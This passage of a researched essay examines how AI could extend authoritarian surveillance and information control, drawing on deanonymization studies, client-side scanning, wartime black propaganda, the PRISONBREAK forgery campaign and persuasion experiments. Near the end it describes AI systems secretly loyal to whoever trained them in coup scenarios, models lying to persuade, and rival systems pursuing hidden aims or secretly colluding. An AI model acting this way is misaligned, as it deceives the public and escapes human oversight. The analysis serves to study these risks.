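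Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named none of the reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar. A factory worker who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this method.

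Police can compare an anonymous text with writing they hold, such as school essays, job applications and private messages. *I Am No One* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's style, found that five sample texts were enough for a stable profile of sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Soviet officials had to collect typing samples, but a government that runs the schools and messaging services already has writing samples from almost everyone.

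Police can look for biographical clues as well as style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News and had an AI agent search the web for the owners. The agent found 226 of them, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each search cost $1 to $4, so 100,000 such searches would cost at most $400,000.

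These owners had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. Searches also become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to forum accounts, they found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates but 55% among 89,000. They project about 27% among 100 million, though that is far beyond their data.

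Both methods threaten authors more than copyists, because a retyped essay keeps its author's style. A dry bulletin like the *Chronicle* would also offer fewer clues to its author's identity than a personal essay.

Anna can disguise her style by having a language model rewrite her text. When Desai and colleagues tried this on a smaller set of private reviews, two models' success rate at identifying the authors fell from about 41% to 15%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that using the clues its agent had found to guide the rewriting also made authors harder to identify. But if the government controls every language model in the country, Anna would have to let officials see her draft unless she had a smuggled model on a computer that nobody inspects.

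An AI system could in principle refuse to unmask people, as a sympathetic officer might, but the two Claude models in Desai and colleagues' tests refused less than 2% of the time. The company that supplies a model can also step in. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had misused Claude. But a government with its own models doesn't need a foreign company's consent.

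### Inspection on the phone itself

Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the message has to be readable on the sender's and recipient's devices. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) explains that client-side scanning examines content on the user's device. If Anna photographs a typescript and sends it to Ben through an encrypted app, software on her phone can read the page before the app encrypts it.

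North Korea's phones already delete files that lack a state-approved signature, a method suited to a country that allows people very little. An AI model on the phone could let people share their own photographs and messages while checking them for particular ideas, and it might recognise a forbidden essay that no censor had seen.

Democratic governments have sought scanning for other purposes. In June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on phones and tablets, according to Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026). It threatened to legislate if they did not. *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), a statement against the plan, objected that people would have to prove their age or have all their content scanned. The plan was meant to protect children, not to censor politics, but once phones contain software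 that examines every image, whoever controls the updates can change what it looks for.

Scanning software also flags some innocent content. *Chat Control* (2026), a law journal article on a European Union proposal to detect child abuse material, examines these false positives. The Internet Society adds that people may reverse-engineer the software, which could help them evade it. Anna's surest way to avoid the scanner is to keep the text off her phone and go back to paper.

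### How much copying can survive

Suppose a typist makes six copies of a text and hands them to six readers, and one reader in four retypes it. Each typing then leads on average to 6 × ¼ = 1.5 more. If police catch a share p of the handovers before the reader can retype the text, the average falls to

R = 1.5 × (1 − p)

The text keeps spreading only while R is greater than 1, so p has to stay below one third. If police catch 20% of handovers, R is 1.2, and 100 typings lead to about 620 in the tenth generation. If they catch 40%, R is 0.9, and the tenth generation has only about 35. Even then, one typing leads to an average of ten in all, counting the first, which produce 60 copies before the text dies out.

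This assumes that the network loses only one copy each time a reader is caught. In Case 24, the KGB needed suspects to talk to get from one reader to the next. Phone location records and cameras can show whom a reader has met, even if she refuses to answer questions. Ryan and colleagues report that after China's protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities traced people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police. Officers visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

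Now suppose each caught copy leads police to its typist with probability t, and they then seize all six copies before anyone can retype them. Anna's copy survives only if police don't catch it and don't reach the typist through any of the other five:

R = 1.5 × (1 − p) × (1 − tp)⁵

If police catch one handover in ten and trace none of them, R is 1.35 and the text spreads, but if they trace every one they catch, R is about 0.8 and the text dies out. The table gives the share of handovers police have to catch to stop the spread. The second row is for a duplicator that makes 100 copies instead of a typewriter, on the assumption that one reader in four duplicates the text again.

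| Copies made each time | No tracing | Half of catches traced | Every catch traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 6.3% | 3.2% |

The duplicator makes the text almost impossible to stop unless police trace the handovers they catch. Tracing makes the duplicator worse than the typewriter, because any one of 100 readers can expose all the others. If police trace every handover they catch, the safest number of copies is about eleven, and they can still stop the text by catching only 9% of handovers.

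The model leaves out three factors that would help the police. As arrests increase, fewer readers will retype a text. Friends often give copies to people who have already read it. Police may also trace the chain back through earlier typists instead of stopping at one.

It also leaves out ways around them. Several people can read one copy, and a typist can leave copies in a hiding place instead of meeting anyone. A text may keep circulating in a village without cameras after it has disappeared from the capital. A foreign station that receives a single copy can broadcast it to millions of people, whatever the value of R. There are no good estimates of p or t for any real network, so the exact percentages matter less than how sharply tracing lowers them.

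### Why a radio is harder to find than a phone

A phone or satellite terminal has to transmit to stay connected, even when its owner isn't sending a message, while a radio only has to receive. Many radios still leak a faint signal from their oscillator, a circuit that helps tune in a station. A crystal set, the simplest kind of radio, has no oscillator and needs no battery, but it can pick up only strong stations.

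Suppose a phone transmits a fifth of a watt and a radio leaks two billionths of a watt, which is 100 million times less. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a detector must be 10,000 times closer to find the radio. If it can find the phone from ten kilometres away, it can find the radio only within one metre. Real devices vary, and better software can pick out weaker signals, but police would still need detectors very close to the listeners.

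The phones and televisions already in many homes have microphones that could also pick up a foreign programme, and software could match the sound to the broadcast without a police officer having to listen. Anna can avoid this by using earphones, or by listening in a shed and leaving her phone in the house. She still has to get a radio, which the government can ban from sale, and hide it from searches.

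### Would the surveillance be near complete?

The argument that it would be depends largely on how well the different systems could work together. China's "city brains" combine cameras, sensors and official records. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to Ryan and colleagues. A 2023 tender for a town in the district called for software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that officers in Hangzhou had arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes of the system matching him to a man in the street. Hong Kong announced plans for its own city brain in September 2026.

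Recent patents would extend this to sound. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals to feed data from cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports into AI models that warn police as an incident begins. In January 2026, people in Tehran chanted from their windows. With enough microphones, police might be able to locate the windows such chants came from.

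AI could also enforce laws that no police force has enough officers for. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in 2026, forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law that broad.

Much of this evidence describes what officials want to buy or successes they chose to publicise. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025. But crime can fall for many reasons, and patents and tenders do not show that a system works.

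Joining the records together has been difficult. In *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, the blogger netaskari describes China's provincial police bureaus as notoriously fragmented and points out that collecting information is easier than processing it. In the RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) see AI as a way for China's leaders to work around this bureaucracy without restructuring it, but warn that AI may create new vulnerabilities.

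Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that more data and better engineering can't remove a basic tradeoff in predicting who is dangerous. A low threshold for flagging people catches many who are innocent and may provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. They say this is especially true because opponents are rare, citizens adapt and local officials manipulate the figures.

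Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million copy forbidden texts. A system that flags 90% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, produces 900 correct names and about 100,000 false ones. Police who raid every address will anger many loyal citizens. But AI also makes it easy to check again. If a second test is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 810 copyists and about 1,000 innocent people remain flagged. In practice, two tests often make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The government must still choose between missing copyists and accusing innocent people, but the trade-off may become small enough for a ruthless government to accept.

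China's protests of 2022 support both sides. People held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find, and within weeks the government announced that it would broadly relax its Covid rules. Its cameras had not prevented the protests, though they later helped police find people who took part. Language models have advanced since then, so surveillance might now detect more of the planning.

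Near-complete surveillance is already a realistic prospect for people who organise by phone or meet in a large Chinese city. It is much less likely to cover a conversation in a field, a sheet of paper in a village or a radio under a blanket, because a government would have to install and power sensors in all these places and repair them when they broke or somebody smashed them.

It would also need people to act on what the sensors found. Software can flag Ben in seconds, but someone has to arrest and guard him. In October 1989, the security forces in Leipzig could find the marchers without AI, and they let the marchers pass. A government with AI needs fewer such people and can watch them more closely, but they can still refuse. If robots made the arrests and repaired the cameras, neither a human ruler nor an AI system acting on its own behalf would need these people's cooperation.

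## Forged voices and the loss of a free outside

A government that can't find a hidden radio can still try to deceive the person listening to it. AI makes it much easier to imitate a foreign station, a dissident writer or a neighbour. Listeners also need a genuine station, and every foreign station in the eight cases broadcast from a country that the listeners' government did not control.

### British stations that posed as German ones

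In May 1941 a man who called himself Der Chef ("the chief") began broadcasting to Germans on short wave. He sounded like a Prussian officer who was loyal to Hitler but despised Nazi party officials. He was really Peter Seckelmann, a Berliner who had left Germany before the war and was speaking from a studio in the English countryside. The broadcasts were black propaganda, which hides or falsifies its source. Sefton Delmer, a British journalist born in Berlin, created the character and went on to run some 40 radio projects for the Political Warfare Executive, the body that had ended the V campaign.

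Rowen (2003), in a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, describes some of Delmer's tricks. Der Chef's first programme referred to an earlier one, so that Nazi monitors would think they had missed it. He also read messages in an easily broken code. One told imaginary conspirators to meet at the Odeon, and Germany had hundreds of Odeon cinemas for the police to watch. According to *The Perils of Propaganda*, a review of Peter Pomerantsev's book about Delmer, American officials also believed Der Chef was real, until a British intelligence officer went to Washington to tell President Roosevelt that the programmes were fake.

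From 1943 Delmer's Soldatensender Calais pretended to be a German forces' station in occupied France. It used Aspidistra, a 500-kilowatt transmitter in southern England that even cheap German radios could pick up. Most of what it broadcast was true. Smithsonian magazine quotes Delmer's formula as "cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt", meaning that accurate news and good music surrounded each damaging item. After the Allied landings in Normandy, German commanders who had lost contact with their own side reportedly updated their maps from the station's reports. Rowen writes that the reports were accurate 99 times out of 100, but that the hundredth could lead troops into a trap.

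Many listeners knew that the station was British. Pomerantsev, quoted in The Spectator Australia, thinks they tuned in partly because the pretence protected them. A soldier caught listening could claim he had thought the station was German.

In March 1945 the British began using the Aspidistra transmitter to take over the frequencies of real German stations. On 30 March they warned listeners in Berlin and Hamburg that the Allies were making false telephone calls, and told them to confirm any instruction by calling back. These calls would have slowed orders and strained a telephone network that was already failing. On 9 April the British invited people to move to seven "bomb-free zones" that did not exist. German stations responded by announcing that the enemy was broadcasting counterfeit instructions on their frequencies. The British then put the same announcement in front of their own false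 messages.

Nobody knows how much difference these stations made. British officials destroyed almost all the records at the end of the war and dropped a plan to survey Germans about the stations. Goebbels called the propaganda from Calais "very clever" in his diary for November 1943, but the rest of the evidence is mostly anecdotes, many of them from Delmer himself.

### A different lie for each listener

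Delmer needed native speakers, gossip from prisoners of war and one of the most powerful transmitters in the world. Software can now imitate a particular announcer's voice from recordings, and a language model can write scripts in any dialect all day. A government that controls the phone network doesn't need a large transmitter to deliver the forged broadcasts.

AI could also forge samizdat. A model could write an issue of a bulletin like the *Chronicle* in the right dry style, with names, dates and a plausible trial. Radio Liberty's staff checked samizdat against Soviet newspapers and their own card indexes, but a government that runs the newspapers could print reports to match the forgery. Readers would still consider who had given them the text, but if one trusted person passed it on in good faith, the forgery would spread from reader to reader like any other issue.

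A forged text might be meant to identify its readers. During the Second World War, the British dropped perfect counterfeit ration books on Germany. Goebbels had crude copies made and dropped on his own people so that the police could arrest those who used them. A forged bulletin announcing a meeting could expose its readers in the same way, and after a few arrests people would fear genuine bulletins too.

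Aspidistra could only broadcast the same lie to everyone on a frequency, but a forger using AI can send each person a different one, which is especially harmful to common knowledge. Suppose a foreign station asks ten people to meet on the bridge at six, and each will go only if she expects at least five of the others to come. A forger who controls their phones uses the announcer's voice to send five of them to five different places. Anna gets the genuine message, but only four others do, so too few people would come to the bridge even if all five trusted what they heard.

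The forger may not need to change that many. If only one message is false but people know that such forgeries are common, Anna can't tell how many of the others received the same version as she did. She may stay at home even though eight of them did. This can work even if nobody believes the lie, as long as people doubt that the others heard the truth.

Anna and Ben can discover the forgery by comparing their messages face to face, though they won't know which message is genuine. But people compare forbidden messages only with those they already trust, and these are the people whose views they least need a broadcast to learn.

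### PRISONBREAK

A 2025 campaign aimed at Iranians shows what AI forgery could do then. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found more than 50 fake X accounts urging Iranians to overthrow their government. They called the network PRISONBREAK. The accounts dated from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025.

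On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 p.m., one of the accounts posted a video that appeared to show the explosion at the prison entrance. The video was AI-generated, but several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

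From 12:36 the accounts told people that the area was safe and that they should go to Evin and free the prisoners. One post reached 46,000 views, while the others got almost no response. No crowd freed the prisoners, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon. Anyone who followed the advice would have entered a bombed prison, while the people running the accounts were probably nowhere near it.

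The network also posted a picture of a forged BBC Persian article claiming that senior officials were fleeing the country. It said the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why nobody could find it on the BBC's website. The BBC confirmed that it had never published the article.

Between 20 and 22 June the accounts urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m., and posted at least nine videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so. Some were old recordings presented as new, and others combined pictures from one video with chanting from another. Each video received 20,000 to 60,000 views. In January 2026 real chanting at the same hour showed people in Tehran that their neighbours were angry. The forged videos imitated this kind of evidence, but they could mislead people only about places out of earshot, because anyone in Tehran could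 open a window at eight and hear whether their own street was chanting.

Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working for one most likely ran the network, because its operators seem to have known about the air strikes beforehand. They could not prove this, and did not rule out an American agency. They also found little engagement from real users, and suspect that the operators paid to promote some posts. The campaign is good evidence that forging news has become easy, but it gives no sign that forged news can start a revolt. It may also have harmed genuine witnesses, because the government's supporters can more plausibly dismiss real videos of Iranian protests once foreign agents have posted fake ones.

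### How well AI persuades

An AI system that ran every domestic channel could also argue with each citizen individually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In the average test condition, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For one model, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. A domestic chatbot would have an advantage over a foreign radio station, which can't answer its listeners' questions.

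In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the newer models were also more persuasive than campaign advertising. Chatting with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. The model wrote about 600 words per conversation, while the video lasted a minute at most, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

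Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to add little. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion, the persuasive effect rose by only 0.43 points. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with 900 people that is often cited as evidence that tailoring adds a lot. GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it, but this comparison changes both the speaker and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. Even if personalised lies were no more persuasive than a single lie, they would still damage common knowledge because they differ from one another.

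The evidence on whether truth has an advantage is mixed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that was free to lie. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100, and when it argued against, belief fell by 12.1. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. An honest station would therefore lose little by sticking to the facts, but a dishonest one may be just as persuasive if it is free to invent them.

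These were paid volunteers in free countries. In related experiments on elections, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People under an information monopoly might be easier to persuade because they rarely hear the other side. But they might also distrust the official chatbot, as many Poles distrusted state television.

### How listeners could recognise a genuine station

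The simplest protection is a channel that can't carry different messages to different people, such as short-wave radio, which sends one programme to everyone in range. A government could drown it out with forgeries from local transmitters, a different one in each city, but it could not send a separate one to each flat. Anna and her neighbours would at least have heard the same thing. An old radio therefore protects common knowledge better than a phone does, and it is also harder to find.

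Phrases agreed in advance can show that a message is genuine. In wartime Italy, a forger who wanted to send partisans to the wrong meadow would have had to know that "The hen laid an egg" was their signal. But the method works only for small groups, because the police would soon learn a phrase that a million people knew. It also fails if the police capture somebody who knows the phrase. Between 1942 and 1944, German intelligence used the radios and codes of captured agents in the Netherlands to convince SOE in London that its network there was still free. SOE kept sending agents and weapons, and the Germans captured nearly all of them.

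Digital signatures could solve the problem for a large audience. A foreign station could sign its bulletins the way North Korea's censors sign approved files. Each bulletin would have to include the date, or a forger could replay an old one. But listeners need a device to check the signatures, and if the government controls their phones, it can make forgeries appear genuine. Listeners would then need a smuggled device, and the station's public key from somebody they trust.

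Listeners can also check reports against what they see. A station that correctly describes yesterday's strike at the local mill must have a source there, and it becomes more credible if it gets hundreds of such reports right and corrects its mistakes. This check has a weakness, since Soldatensender Calais's accuracy was what made its lies dangerous. But a government that forges a foreign station to deceive its own people has a problem that Delmer did not. To earn their trust, it must tell them things it would prefer to hide, such as news of the strike.

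### Caplan's argument about free rivals

A station can do all this only if it has somewhere safe to broadcast from. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that free countries also endanger totalitarian governments through their effect on the people who will inherit power.

Every dictator dies, so a totalitarian government lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. Keeping future leaders completely ignorant of the outside world could protect that belief, but while free countries exist, a government that shuts out their knowledge will fall dangerously behind them. It therefore has to let some of its elite learn about the outside, and they may find that people live better there. In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that such states must expose potential successors to "demoralizing outside influences". A totalitarian world government could last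 much longer, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and its future leaders would have nothing to compare it with.

The Soviet case supports this fairly well, if Oleg Kalugin was right that Radio Liberty influenced the party elite, from which Mikhail Gorbachev came. But seeing a free country evidently doesn't convert every heir to a dictatorship. North Korea's Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and has tightened control over foreign media since taking power.

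Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork (Econlib, 2008). The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, also feared such a government but thought it unlikely. He put the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50%", even if a world government came into being.

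Others think having no world authority is the greater danger. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replied to critics of government that anarchy has risks too, and argued for stronger global governance to deal with catastrophes. The two concerns are partly compatible. Countries could agree to inspect one another's most dangerous technology and still keep their own governments, courts and broadcasters. Caplan's warning applies much more strongly to a single authority that replaces those institutions.

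AI could weaken Caplan's mechanism even without a world government. An AI system doesn't grow old, so a government run by one might never need an heir. A human dictator could also leave instructions for an AI system to enforce after his death. The succession problem would not disappear entirely, because newer systems would probably replace older ones and might have different aims.

### How AI could come to control the channels

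*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a way a small group could seize power suddenly. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, the group could take over without their help. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's leaders, or they might secretly serve someone who had trained them to do so. Such a coup would probably begin in one country.

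*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower route that requires no plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. As AI replaces people in more of these roles, this dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. The competitive pressure to replace them would operate in every country at once. Editors, censors and broadcasters, including those at foreign stations, might hand over their work to AI one task at a time. There might be no single seizure of power for anyone abroad to report.

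Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of such scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adopt new technology and that people can keep control of it in the meantime. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, but a more capable model does not automatically gain authority over an army or a broadcaster. Rival companies and governments would also have strong reasons to stop any one system from controlling everything. Control of every country's channels is therefore considerably less likely than control of one country's, though gradual disempowerment would not require a single dominant system.

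### One country, most countries or all of them

If AI controlled only one country's channels, much of what helped earlier opponents would remain. Foreign stations could still broadcast into the country, and exiles could publish abroad. Free countries could use their own AI systems to detect forgeries and look for gaps in the jamming. The government would still have to keep up with its rivals, so Caplan's mechanism could operate if humans remained in charge. Foreign help would depend on politics abroad. In 2025, for example, the United States and South Korea closed most of their stations broadcasting to North Korea.

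If AI controlled most countries' channels, the few free countries left could still reach large areas by short wave, but getting news out of the others would be much harder. Polish strikers relied on Western correspondents in Warsaw, and East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. People surrounded by similarly controlled countries would have no friendly border to cross and few foreign visitors to carry letters out.

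The controlled countries could also share jammers and concentrate them on the few foreign stations left, as North Korea could after the cuts of 2025. They could use the transmitters they gained from fallen countries to imitate the stations that had closed. The remaining free countries might also give up broadcasting in return for being left alone.

If AI controlled every country's channels, no foreign channel would be independent of it. Opponents could still copy texts by hand or run small transmitters in secret. The Polish underground did both under martial law, but supporters abroad supplied it. If a broadcaster were captured, it would have no colleagues in a free country to continue its work. Forgeries would also be harder to expose, because no independent newsroom could compare them with its own reports.

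Several AI systems, or several governments using them, might divide control of the world's countries and compete with one another. One of them might then broadcast to another's population, as Britain did to Germany. The broadcasts would come from outside the rival's control, but not from a free country.

### Would people trust a rival AI system?

People deceived by an AI would probably still accept a correction from one. Costello and colleagues used a model to make people believe a conspiracy theory. Minutes later, they told the participants that it had misled them and had a second AI conversation correct its claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But human researchers had told the participants which conversation to trust, and nobody would do that for a listener choosing between two rival systems.

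The same experiment gives reason to doubt that listeners would choose well. Participants' trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that argued against it. They also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and the model itself as more collaborative. A rival system could win an audience by being agreeable and well informed while it pursued its own aims.

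Listeners don't have to trust a station's motives to learn from it. Many Germans used Soldatensender Calais while knowing that Britain ran it, because much of its news was better than their own government's. People could treat a rival AI system the same way, believing its report of a strike that a cousin had seen but being much more careful with its advice on when to rise up. If two systems that are trying to discredit each other report the same massacre, the two reports together are better evidence than either alone. They are weaker evidence if the systems learned from the same data, and worth very little if the systems have secretly agreed on what to tell people.
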